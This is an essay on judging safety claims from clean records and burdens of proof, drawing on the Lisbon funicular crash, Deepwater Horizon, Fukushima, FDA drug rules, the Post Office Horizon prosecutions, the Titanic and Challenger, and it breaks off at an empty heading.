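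The cable broke inside a fitting, where even a careful inspector could not have seen the damage unless mechanics dismantled the fitting. Sábado's *Relatório sobre acidente do elevador da Glória aponta responsabilidade à Carris* reports that the investigators found the wires there had broken progressively, so damage had been building up out of sight. C was zero for that part of the cable, and a daily visual inspection gave no more protection than a yearly one. The investigators have not decided whether any sign of damage would have been visible nearby.

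A separate audit by CATIM, a Portuguese engineering centre, found no evidence that anyone had magnetically tested the cable after its installation in 2024 (Diário de Notícias, *Funiculares de Lisboa. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos*). Magnetic tests can find broken wires inside a cable, but they work less well near its end fittings, where this cable failed.

### Six hundred days without an incident

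The cable did not meet Carris's specification. Its maker had not certified it for carrying passengers, and it was unsuitable for use with swivels at its ends, which both Glória and its sister line, Lavra, had. When Carris bought the cables in 2022, it sent suppliers the specification for a cable on another Lisbon lift, changing only the diameter.

The cable that broke after 337 days was the wrong type, but the investigators said they could not yet tell whether its type had played any part in the break, because identical cables had run without incident for 601 days on Glória and 606 days on Lavra. They were certain that other factors had contributed to the accident.

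The two earlier cables support that last point. If this type of cable always broke within a year under these conditions, neither could have lasted 600 days. But they are weak evidence that the type of cable made no difference. Because cables wear, the evidence should be counted in whole cable lives rather than days, and there were only two. With 95% confidence, two successes out of two rule out only a failure probability above about 78% per life. If this type of cable had a one in three chance of breaking within 600 days, two of them would still both survive 44% of the time.

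The fittings that held the cables may also have differed. Workers cast the wires at each end into a metal plug. According to Sábado, staff had passed this method down for generations without a written procedure. A cable from the same batch could have had a worse plug, or an identical plug could have suffered more from the swivel. The 601-day record cannot distinguish between these explanations, but laboratory tests on the broken end might.

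The cable's service record was also shorter than first reported. In September, GPIAAF had written that Glória had used this type of cable for about six years. *Lusa's Lisbon funicular cable in use since 2022, not 2019 (2025)* reports the correction, along with a newspaper's claim that Carris had given the investigators wrong information. Anyone relying on the original figure would have credited the wrong cable with several years of safe service that the correct cable had provided.

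All of this is provisional. The investigators revised their estimate of the car's speed at first impact from about 60 km/h in September to between 41 and 49 km/h in October. The Portuguese news outlet Sol reports that the investigators expect to finish technical tests by the end of November 2026 and publish the final report near the end of March 2027. Some of the tests will destroy what they examine, so the investigators are carrying them out jointly with prosecutors.

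They have little outside experience to draw on, since no similar vehicles exist beyond Glória and Lavra. 24notícias' *Um ano depois, os funiculares históricos de Lisboa continuam parados* (2026) describes how they have been using Lavra's two cars as working models to study the brakes. Engineers could probably have used the same cars to measure the strength of the brakes before the accident.

The investigators also recommended that Carris keep its funiculars closed until an independent body with experience of such systems has reassessed the cable attachments and brakes. The Graça funicular was the first to reopen, in April 2026, after a Portuguese institute and a Spanish company carried out specialist tests, according to RTP's *GPIAAF formalizou recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT*.

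### Shearing a pipe on the seabed

Offshore drillers depend on a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well. If oil and gas surge up the well, the last resort is usually a blind shear ram, a pair of blades that should cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Crews routinely check that the valves move and hold pressure, but they don't normally test the blades by cutting a pipe on the seabed.

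In its *Mini Shear Study* (2002) for the American offshore regulator, the consultancy West Engineering Services reviewed workshop tests of the blades that blowout preventers use to cut and seal drill pipe. Of the seven new rigs with test results, five had preventers that cut and sealed the pipe. When the consultants allowed for conditions in the planned wells, including the pressure that pushes against the blades in deep water, only three of six succeeded. These samples are tiny, but they gave the industry a specific reason to doubt that a preventer that passed in the workshop would work on the seabed.

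On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people, and the rig's blowout preventer did not seal the well. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that examined the preventer for the US government, reported in 2011 that the drill pipe had buckled. The buckling pushed part of the pipe outside the reach of the blades, so they could not close fully. A workshop test on a straight, centred pipe would not have revealed that weakness, even at the right pressure.

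The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, also found hidden faults in the preventer's controls. Its 2014 report described two control units, either of which should have been able to close the blades automatically. In one, faulty wiring had drained a battery. In the other, someone had wired a valve so that its two electric coils worked against each other. The board thought this second unit worked anyway, because another flat battery had disabled one of the opposing coils. According to the board, the blades closed on the night of the accident and punctured the bent pipe, but Det Norske Veritas thought they had closed two days later.

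American rules at the time did not require crews to test that automatic system on the seabed. Such a test could have uncovered the wiring faults, but not the problem with buckled pipe. The system would also have passed if two faults had happened to cancel each other out during the test.

### A condenser nobody had seen working

Equipment can also fail its users because they don't know what it looks like when it works. Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor without pumps. Steam rises from the reactor into pipes that pass through a tank of water, condenses, and flows back down. The water in the tank boils, and its steam escapes through vents in the side of the building.

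After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the condensers started automatically. Operators then switched them on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. When the tsunami flooded the plant less than an hour after the earthquake, the operators lost the condensers' controls and the lights that showed whether their valves were open. The loss of power also triggered a safety feature meant for a burst pipe, which signalled the valves to close. Designers had intended closing the valves to be the safe response to a fault in the detection circuit, but this time it shut off the cooling.

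The Japanese government's investigation committee, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, found that none of the operators on duty had ever run the condensers in actual use. They had heard from older colleagues that a working condenser produced a lot of steam and noise. For hours, managers in the plant's emergency centre believed that the condensers were cooling the reactor. When some of the lights came back that evening, operators opened two valves and saw steam, but it soon stopped. They closed one of the valves again because they feared that the tank had run dry.

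If the operators had watched the condensers run during a planned shutdown, they might have recognised much earlier that the reactor had no cooling. This might not have saved the reactor, because other valves on the same pipes were inside its containment, needed a power supply the plant no longer had, and may have been partly closed. But the managers could have started looking several hours sooner for another way to get water into the reactor. A test with the condensers disconnected from the reactor might have shown that the valves moved, without letting the operators see the condensers running.

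### Diesel generators in tests and in emergencies

The plant's emergency diesel generators did better at first. Every available generator started when the earthquake cut off outside power. The tsunami then flooded all but one of them or the equipment they needed. Years of successful starts on dry ground were evidence that the generators would start after a power loss, but not that they would keep working in a flood.

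Diesel generators are useful for comparing tests with emergencies because nuclear plants have many of them and start them often. American plants typically start each one every month and run it for at least an hour. In *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), Steven Eide and colleagues estimated their failure rates from records in which tests far outnumber real emergencies. The generators failed to start in about 4.5 of every 1,000 attempts. They failed during the first hour in about 2.9 of every 1,000 runs, and after that about 0.85 times per 1,000 hours of operation.

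A generator has about a 0.7% chance of failing in a one-hour test, but in an emergency it may have to run for a day. At 0.85 failures per 1,000 hours, the other 23 hours raise the chance of failure to about 2.7%, nearly four times as high, even if an emergency is no harder on the engine than a test. A safety case that quoted the monthly pass rate of over 99% as the generator's reliability would leave out most of the risk. American plants therefore also run their generators for much longer, usually 24 hours, every 18 to 24 months.

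An emergency may well be harder on a generator's engine than a monthly test. Operators can warm and lubricate the engine before the test and increase its load gradually, partly because sudden cold starts wear it out. When the outside supply fails, the generator has to start within seconds and begin powering large pumps one after another. Whatever caused the power cut may also have done damage that makes this more difficult.

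Real demands are too rare to measure this difference precisely. *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide et al., 2005) estimated that an operating American reactor loses its outside power about 0.036 times a year, or once in 28 years. Suppose there are a hundred reactors with two generators each. They make 2,400 monthly test starts a year, but only about seven starts in response to a real loss of power. Over thirty years, we would expect about one failure to start in a real loss of power if the generators were as reliable as in tests, and about two if they were twice as likely to fail. The chance of seeing no failures would be 38% in the first case and 14% in the second.

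Even a whole country's experience of real emergencies could therefore fail to reveal a doubling of the failure rate. Plants can learn more by making some tests resemble an emergency. During planned shutdowns, American plants periodically cut the normal power supply to the safety equipment and let the generators start and pick up the load by themselves. These tests cause some wear on the engines and don't show whether the generators would work in a flood.

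## Who has to prove what

Regulators have to decide whether nuclear plants may run even when too few real emergencies have tested the backup generators. Their decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The American lawyer James Bradley Thayer showed in the 1890s that "burden of proof" covers two separate duties.

The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to make a point worth arguing about. English lawyers usually call it the evidential burden. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides. On the funicular, the inspector might first have to produce evidence, such as a photograph of rust on the brake. The manager would then have to persuade her that the brake works.

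A presumption is a rule that treats something as true until someone produces evidence against it. Suppose the railway's rules presume that a brake with a current certificate is sound, and the inspector produces her photograph. Thayer thought the presumption would then disappear, and both sides would argue as if it had never existed. Edmund Morgan, a later American scholar of evidence, thought this made presumptions too weak. In his view, the inspector would still have to persuade the decision-maker that the brake was unsound.

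### The same evidence, opposite decisions

Suppose the inspector initially thinks the brake is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the brake then passes a test that catches half of all unsafe brakes. The probability that it is unsafe falls to 33%. Suppose also that whichever side bears the burden of persuasion must meet a 95% standard of proof.

The probability that the brake is safe is only 67%, which is too low to prove it safe and too high to prove it unsafe. The car therefore stays in the station if the manager has to prove that the brake is safe, but runs if the inspector has to prove that it is unsafe. Engineers later said that the burden of proof was reversed in this way on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch.

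The burden of proof decides more cases when the standard of proof is higher. With a 95% standard, it decides every case in which the probability that the brake is unsafe lies between 5% and 95%. If the standard were "more likely than not", the burden would matter only when the evidence was exactly balanced, so at 67% the manager would win no matter who had to prove the point.

### How sure is sure enough

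Decision theory offers a way to choose the standard. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe. Count stopping as zero. If the system is safe, proceeding gains a benefit B, which a wrong decision to stop would forgo. If it is unsafe, proceeding brings a net loss L, meaning the expected harm minus whatever benefit people get in the meantime. The expected value of proceeding is

(1 − p)B − pL

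This is above zero when B > p(B + L), so the rule is to proceed only if

p < B/(B + L)

In the funicular example, the cable has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a year, and sixty people die if the brake then fails. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, running for a year with an unsafe brake causes an expected £120,000 of harm. If the alternative is a bus, and passengers value the funicular at £12,000 a year more, then B is £12,000, L is £108,000 and the threshold is 10%. The manager, who puts the chance of an unsafe brake at 2%, should run the car, while the inspector, who puts it at 33%, should stop it. If the bus were so much worse that B was £48,000, the threshold would rise to 40% and both should run the car.

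In *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), the lawyer John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to criminal trials. A jury that thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if it is at least 91% sure. The formula can also be used to work out how a standard of proof weighs the two errors. Requiring the inspector to prove danger with 95% confidence makes sense only if wrongly stopping the car is nineteen times as bad as wrongly running it. Few people who ask critics to prove danger would accept that ratio if they saw it written down.

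### Does the formula make the burden redundant?

One view is that the formula makes a separate burden of proof unnecessary. Once the probability of harm (p), the cost of precautions (B) and the size of the loss (L) are known, the formula gives a decision unless p is exactly at the threshold. On this view, saying that the manager "bears the burden" just means that the threshold is low, and adding a further burden would count the same concern twice.

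The other answer is that p, B and L are seldom known, and the people who supply them have different interests. The inspector may know only that p is between 1% and 40%. If the threshold is 10%, the formula gives no decision until she picks a number, so a default rule has to decide the case. A Bayesian can insist that she pick one anyway, but her choice would determine the result.

The formula also omits the option of finding out more. Suppose a test with sandbags costs £2,000 and always gives the right answer. Testing first has an expected value of (1 − p)B − £2,000, which is better than running the car untested if pL is more than £2,000. With L at £108,000, this is true for any p above about 1.9%, so the test is just worth its cost even on the manager's own estimate of 2%.

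He may still not want to pay for the test. If the railway would owe only £500,000 for each death, the expected cost to it is £30,000 a year and L is £18,000, so the test pays for itself only if p is above 11%. A burden of production corrects this by making him run the test before he runs the car. It also falls on him as the party who can meet it most cheaply. If he refuses a cheap test, the inspector can reasonably suspect that he expects to fail it.

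When one person decides alone using agreed figures, the burden of persuasion is the same as the decision threshold. The burden of production still matters whenever one party holds the evidence and another bears the risk.

### Inductive risk

How much evidence a safety case needs depends on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject the claim that the system is safe, which no test of the system can measure. Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be in ethical terms. For example, we should want more evidence that a drug has no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no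 defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for monkeys but not for children, so no single level of confidence could be right for every user. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that 2% is the right figure, and must have judged the evidence for it good enough.

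In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that scientists make such judgements well before they reach a final probability. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who later re-examined slides of the rats' livers disagreed with the original tumour count and with each other. Whoever classifies a borderline slide risks prompting needless regulation by calling it a tumour, or missing a real danger by calling it harmless.

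In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help determine how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence themselves. For example, a mechanic may record a doubtful slip as a failure because missing a bad brake would be worse than making an unnecessary repair, but the railway's need for income doesn't justify recording a clear slip as a pass. Jeffrey's advice is still useful in a safety case, because if the mechanic reports the doubtful slips separately, readers who weigh the two mistakes differently can redo the calculation.

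### Which hypothesis the test starts from

Statisticians make a similar choice when they pick the null hypothesis, the claim they keep unless the data are strong enough to reject it. Suppose a company compares the rate of heart attacks and strokes in two equal groups of patients, one on a new drug and one not. The risk ratio is the rate in the group on the drug divided by the rate in the other group.

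If the null hypothesis is that the drug does no harm (a risk ratio of 1), critics need evidence to reject it. A small trial will probably not provide enough, and the company can report that it found no harm. If the null hypothesis is that the drug raises the risk by at least a stated margin, the company has to reject it by showing that the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. A small trial will probably fail this test, called a non-inferiority test, so the company has a reason to run a large one.

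The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for trials in which both groups had the same number of events.

| Heart attacks and strokes in both groups | 95% interval for the risk ratio | Harm found? | Ratio of 1.8 excluded? | Ratio of 1.3 excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 to 2.40 | No | No | No |
| 50 | 0.57 to 1.74 | No | Yes | No |
| 250 | 0.78 to 1.28 | No | Yes | Yes |

All three trials "found no harm", but the first is compatible with a drug that more than doubles the risk.

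Choosing the margin requires a separate ethical judgement. If 2% of patients would have a heart attack or stroke each year without the drug, a risk ratio of 1.3 means six more patients per thousand would have one each year, and a ratio of 1.8 means sixteen more.

### The FDA's limits for diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long approved diabetes drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of one of them, rosiglitazone, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Most of the trials were too small and short to show this on their own.

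The FDA responded in December 2008 with guidance that used the margins in the table. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper limit of the 95% interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If the limit was below 1.3 before approval, the company would not usually need that trial. The company thus bore the burden of proof both before and after approval, and the standard became stricter once the drug was on sale.

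If a drug does no harm, a trial needs about 120 events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of 1.8, and about 610, roughly five times as many, to have the same chance of ruling out 1.3. Requiring all 610 events before approval would have delayed useful drugs by years, but requiring none would have left the problem seen with rosiglitazone unsolved.

The large trials that followed found no increase in the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and several found a reduction, which the older, smaller trials could not have shown. In a trial of more than 16,000 patients, saxagliptin easily met the 1.3 limit, but more patients taking it were hospitalized for heart failure (3.5%, against 2.8% on placebo). The limit applied to an outcome that did not include heart failure, so meeting it showed nothing about that risk.

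In draft guidance issued in March 2020, the FDA dropped both limits and instead asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in late-stage trials, including older people and patients with heart or kidney disease. If the comparison group is equally large and 1% of patients have an event each year, the trials would record about 80 events. That is enough to put the upper limit near 1.55 if the two groups fare alike, so trials of this size would often exclude 1.8 but seldom 1.3.

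The FDA pointed to the good results of the earlier trials, much as the funicular manager argued that other railways use the same brake. This argument is fair for a new drug that works the same way as the tested ones, but weaker for one that works differently.

### Section 40: the accused must prove it

In English criminal law, the prosecution normally bears the burden of proof and must make the court sure of guilt, according to *Proving the offence*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors. Section 40 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes an exception. Many duties under the Act require employers to do whatever is "reasonably practicable" for safety, and anyone prosecuted for breaching one must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

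According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, the prosecution must still first prove that the state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, but it doesn't have to identify a specific breach by the employer. The burden of proof then passes to the employer. A failure-free record doesn't prevent a prosecution, because the offence is exposing people to the risk, whether or not anyone was hurt.

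In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused. According to Hansard, he said that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. Defendants therefore have to give reasons they should already have.

Courts later disagreed about what kind of burden Parliament had created. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* reports a Crown Court ruling that the accused need only give enough evidence to raise the issue, which is a burden of production. In December 2002, the Court of Appeal decided in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* that the accused bears the burden of persuasion, on the balance of probabilities. LRB Consulting's *Section 40 is not your friend* warns employers that section 40 survived this challenge.

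Whether an employer must prove his defence or only raise it can decide a case. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that he did everything reasonably practicable. If he bears the burden of persuasion, he hasn't met it and the jury should convict. If he only has to raise the issue, the prosecution must then disprove his defence beyond reasonable doubt. A 40% chance that the defence is true leaves reasonable doubt, so the jury should acquit.

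The Court of Appeal reasoned that employers choose to run a regulated business, know the relevant facts and, at the time, did not face prison. The last reason has been weaker since 2008, when Parliament made prison a possible sentence for most of these offences. The argument from knowledge still holds. A large company can usually explain why it did not fit a guard to a machine, while an inspector would have to reconstruct its costs and options from outside. The argument is weaker for a small employer with few records, who may have acted reasonably but be unable to show it.

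### The presumption that computers work

English law has taken almost the opposite approach to evidence from computers. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced statement unless the party using it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission and did not replace it, and courts now presume that a computer was working correctly. In principle, a defendant only has to show that the software may have been faulty. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the burden then shifts to the party relying on the evidence.

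Post Office prosecutors benefited from this presumption when they used evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. The Post Office had itself argued for the repeal of section 69, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, which counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that Parliament set out to overturn about 900 convictions in 2024. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.7 billion in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office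 scandals*.

At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, the prosecution told the jury that she would have noticed any real computer problem. This was an instance of the unstated premise that Walton found in arguments from ignorance, that if something were true, we would know it. It was false because the system had faults that a sub-postmaster could not have seen, which the Post Office knew about and did not disclose. The barrister Paul Marshall, whose criticism the Solicitors Journal summarises, traces the same mistake to the Law Commission, which he says wrongly believed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them.

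A system that is usually right can still produce unreliable evidence if prosecutors pick out its worst results. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 14, a shortfall is as likely to come from the software as from theft, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. A presumption that computers usually work therefore cannot settle a case that came to court because of an unusual result.

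Defendants have difficulty raising the first doubt. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. In the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) in Hansard, Baroness Chakrabarti argued that the computer presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases. Unlike Section 40, which places the burden on the party with the records, the presumption places a lighter burden on a party who often has none.

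### Attempts at reform

The government has defended part of the present arrangement. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. It also warns that having to prove that every device works could slow down the many prosecutions that use computer evidence, including routine driving cases. The ministry therefore proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

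Some critics would reverse the presumption. Thimbleby argues in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that this would let courts exclude unreliable evidence efficiently, and expects insurers to help close the gap between the reliability courts want and what manufacturers provide. Chakrabarti's first amendment to the 2026 bill would have brought back section 69.

Section 69 was not a strong safeguard, however. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills operated could satisfy it by testifying that they seemed to be working. While section 69 was in force, courts also convicted sub-postmasters who used Capture, an accounting program that came before Horizon. One of them was Patricia Owen, whose 1998 conviction for theft went to the Court of Appeal in October 2025, long after her death. Investigators have concluded that Capture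 probably caused shortfalls, though Flinders reported in 2026 that no court had yet overturned a Capture conviction.

*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Littlewood and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more practical rule, under which the party relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults, the changes made to it and the results of any audits. That party would have to prove the system was reliable only if those records were missing or gave cause for concern. This puts the burden of production on whoever has the records and avoids having to prove every computer's reliability in court. The rule would also have required the Post Office to hand over the evidence that mattered most, though prosecutors willing to hide a fault might also have hidden the list of known faults.

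Parliament has not adopted either approach. Chakrabarti's second amendment, in March 2026, would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. In the debate, recorded in Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said the minister had told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He added that courts in both countries still functioned. But he had the impression that the minister preferred to change court rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Anyone drafting a new rule will have to address Baroness Kidron's question, from the same debate, of how someone can contest a computer's output without proper access to the system.

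In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring someone to establish in every case that a computer was working correctly (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). It approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft would encourage parties to comply with the existing conditions for hearsay evidence. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), left the hearsay rules unchanged. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses to its 2025 consultation, and the presumption remained in force.

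### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a similar dispute. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, says that the proponent of an activity should bear it.

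Supporters of the stronger version argue that the proponent usually knows most about the activity and gains most from it, while other people bear much of the risk. They also argue that some harms can't be undone, so waiting for proof of harm may mean acting too late. Asbestos is a common example. The cancers it causes can take decades to appear, so a clean record over the first ten years would have meant very little. The same arguments appear in debates over the release of AI models.

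Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because inaction carries risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Stopping nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both the step and its alternative, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

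His objection applies to the funicular. With a 2% chance that the brake is unsafe, running the car causes an average of 0.02 × 0.001 × 60, or 0.0012, deaths a year. If the replacement bus would kill more than about one passenger every 830 years on the icy road, closing the line would cause more deaths than it prevented.

Defenders have replied by narrowing the precautionary principle. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it only where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about the gains they might give up. Sunstein himself accepts special caution about catastrophes. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency requirement, which rules out any precaution that the principle, applied in the same way, would also forbid. Anyone using the principle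 to justify a ban on nuclear power would then have to check whether it also forbids the coal power that might replace it.

These replies answer the charge of paralysis, but they require someone to decide which outcomes are unacceptable and which gains matter little. An opponent can dispute both judgments, just as the manager and the inspector could dispute B and L. Gardiner's conditions would also exclude many ordinary safety decisions, including the funicular decision, where engineers can estimate how often cables break.

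Sunstein's objection has less force against a burden of production, which requires a proponent to supply evidence but doesn't forbid an activity until all doubt is gone. The FDA's two limits show how a regulator can ask for some evidence beforehand and more afterwards. Delay can still do harm, and that harm may be too great when a test would take years and people are dying in the meantime. But the sandbag test on the funicular takes about a day, so the manager can run it before the next passengers board, and the bus has to replace the funicular only until he finishes.

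## How accident inquiries have judged the argument from past success

Accident inquiries often have to judge people who had earlier cited a clean record as evidence of safety. Five well-known inquiries, into accidents between 1912 and 2006, examined such arguments and found them inadequate, though not always for the best reasons.

### The Titanic and the Atlantic record

The Titanic struck an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912 and sank with lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard. This was more than the 962 places required by law. The Board of Trade, the government department that regulated British shipping, had set its scale of lifeboats in 1894, when the largest emigrant steamer afloat was 12,952 tons. The scale's top category was "10,000 and upwards", so the 46,328-ton Titanic needed no more lifeboat places than a 10,000-ton ship.

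*Board of Trade's Administration*, in the report of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, quotes in full Sir Alfred Chalmers's explanation of why nobody had extended the lifeboat scale. Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser until 1911, had looked first at the record of casualties and found that Atlantic liners were the safest mode of travel in the world. He thought the state should not impose rules on them "as long as the record was a clean one". He also cited stronger hulls, agreed routes that avoided ice, wireless telegraphy, and the difficulty of launching and manning more boats. In the *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers*, he went further and claimed the record proved that enough boats for a 10,000-ton ship were enough for a 50,000-ton one.

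The record could not prove that, because liners seldom sank and so their lifeboats had seldom had to save anyone. Like the funicular manager, who treated the cable's record as evidence that the brake worked, Chalmers treated the ships' record as evidence that the lifeboats were adequate. A committee of the department's own officers had avoided this mistake in 1886. They noted the trade's "remarkable immunity from loss of life" but still called the boats "quite inadequate" for a disaster to a full ship.

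Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, did not make this point when he rejected Chalmers's argument. He saw "much force" in the explanation but held that it did not justify the delay, because some shipowners already carried more boats than the scale required and the department had begun to revise it. Those reasons show that other people doubted the scale, but they don't explain why the argument for it was wrong. He came closer during the hearing, where the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry records him asking Chalmers whether one ought to wait for a disaster before taking steps to prevent it. Mersey never spoke of a burden of proof, but by asking whether Chalmers's reasons justified the delay, he made the regulator defend the old rule instead of making its critics prove it dangerous.

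Chalmers's practical arguments were better than his argument from the record. The crew had trouble filling the boats they had. Mersey estimated that only 652 people left the ship in boats, about 36 in each. More boats might have saved few additional people without more trained crew to launch them. But even if every existing boat had been full, about a thousand people would have been left behind.

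### Full speed near ice

Captain Smith had warnings of ice but kept up a speed of about 22 knots. *Account of Ship's Journey Across the Atlantic*, another part of the inquiry's report, says liners had ordinarily done this in clear weather for at least a quarter of a century. Captains trusted their lookouts, and the practice was said to have caused no casualties. When a lawyer called it reckless, the ship's second officer, Charles Lightoller, replied that by that standard, practically every commander on the Atlantic was reckless.

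Mersey accepted the evidence of the clean record, but wrote that "the event has proved the practice to be bad". He declined to blame Smith, because Smith had done what other skilled men would have done, but said that any captain who did the same in future would be negligent.

One collision does not prove a practice bad, because even a very small risk will eventually produce an accident. A stronger argument against the liners' practice was available before the Titanic sailed. Suppose liners had passed through ice regions at night 1,000 times without a collision. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 1 in 330 per passage. If a collision would kill 1,500 people, that is an average of up to 4.5 deaths per passage, all to arrive a few hours earlier. A record of that length could not have justified the practice even if the Titanic had reached New York.

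### Lifeboats that the officers did not trust

The inquiry also heard about people who made the opposite mistake. *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* reports that the officers loading the lifeboats feared the boats might buckle if lowered full. The main boats could hold 65 people, but Lightoller judged that he could safely put only about 40 in one of them, according to the *Testimony of Charles H. Lightoller*. He hoped to take on more people from doors lower in the ship's side, but nobody opened them.

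Mersey called the fear "an unfounded apprehension" because the crew had filled one or more boats that night and lowered them safely. A few successes would be weak evidence on their own, but there was better evidence. At the later American Limitation of Liability Hearings, a shipyard witness said that the yard had lowered boats of this make with weights equal to a full load, he believed from the Titanic's sister ship Olympic. The builders also tested the lowering ropes after witnesses had questioned them in court. In the *Testimony of Edward Wilding*, a naval architect at the yard put their strength at about 60 tons, when a loaded boat weighed less than six. Of the two tests, only lowering a fully weighted boat could show whether its hull would buckle.

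The officers were evidently unaware of the earlier test. They treated the boats as unproven, which is usually cautious, but on a sinking ship it left people without places they could have had. There had been no proper boat drill on board, and Mersey recommended that the Board of Trade require such drills.

### Challenger and the eroded seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. After several of those flights, engineers had found O-rings eroded by hot gas, although the design did not allow for any erosion.

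Managers used the depth of the erosion to judge how much safety margin remained. On one flight, gas had eaten about a third of the way through a ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when the damage was about three times as deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticized this reasoning in an appendix to its 1986 report. He argued that if engineers design a bridge to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any cracking. The erosion also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so its depth on the next flight could not be predicted. Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for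 the next.

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four safe flights could hardly show which estimate was right, since they ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 1 in 8. Supporting the managers' figure with the same confidence would have taken some 300,000 safe flights. He gave more weight to the history of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed.

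### The night before the launch

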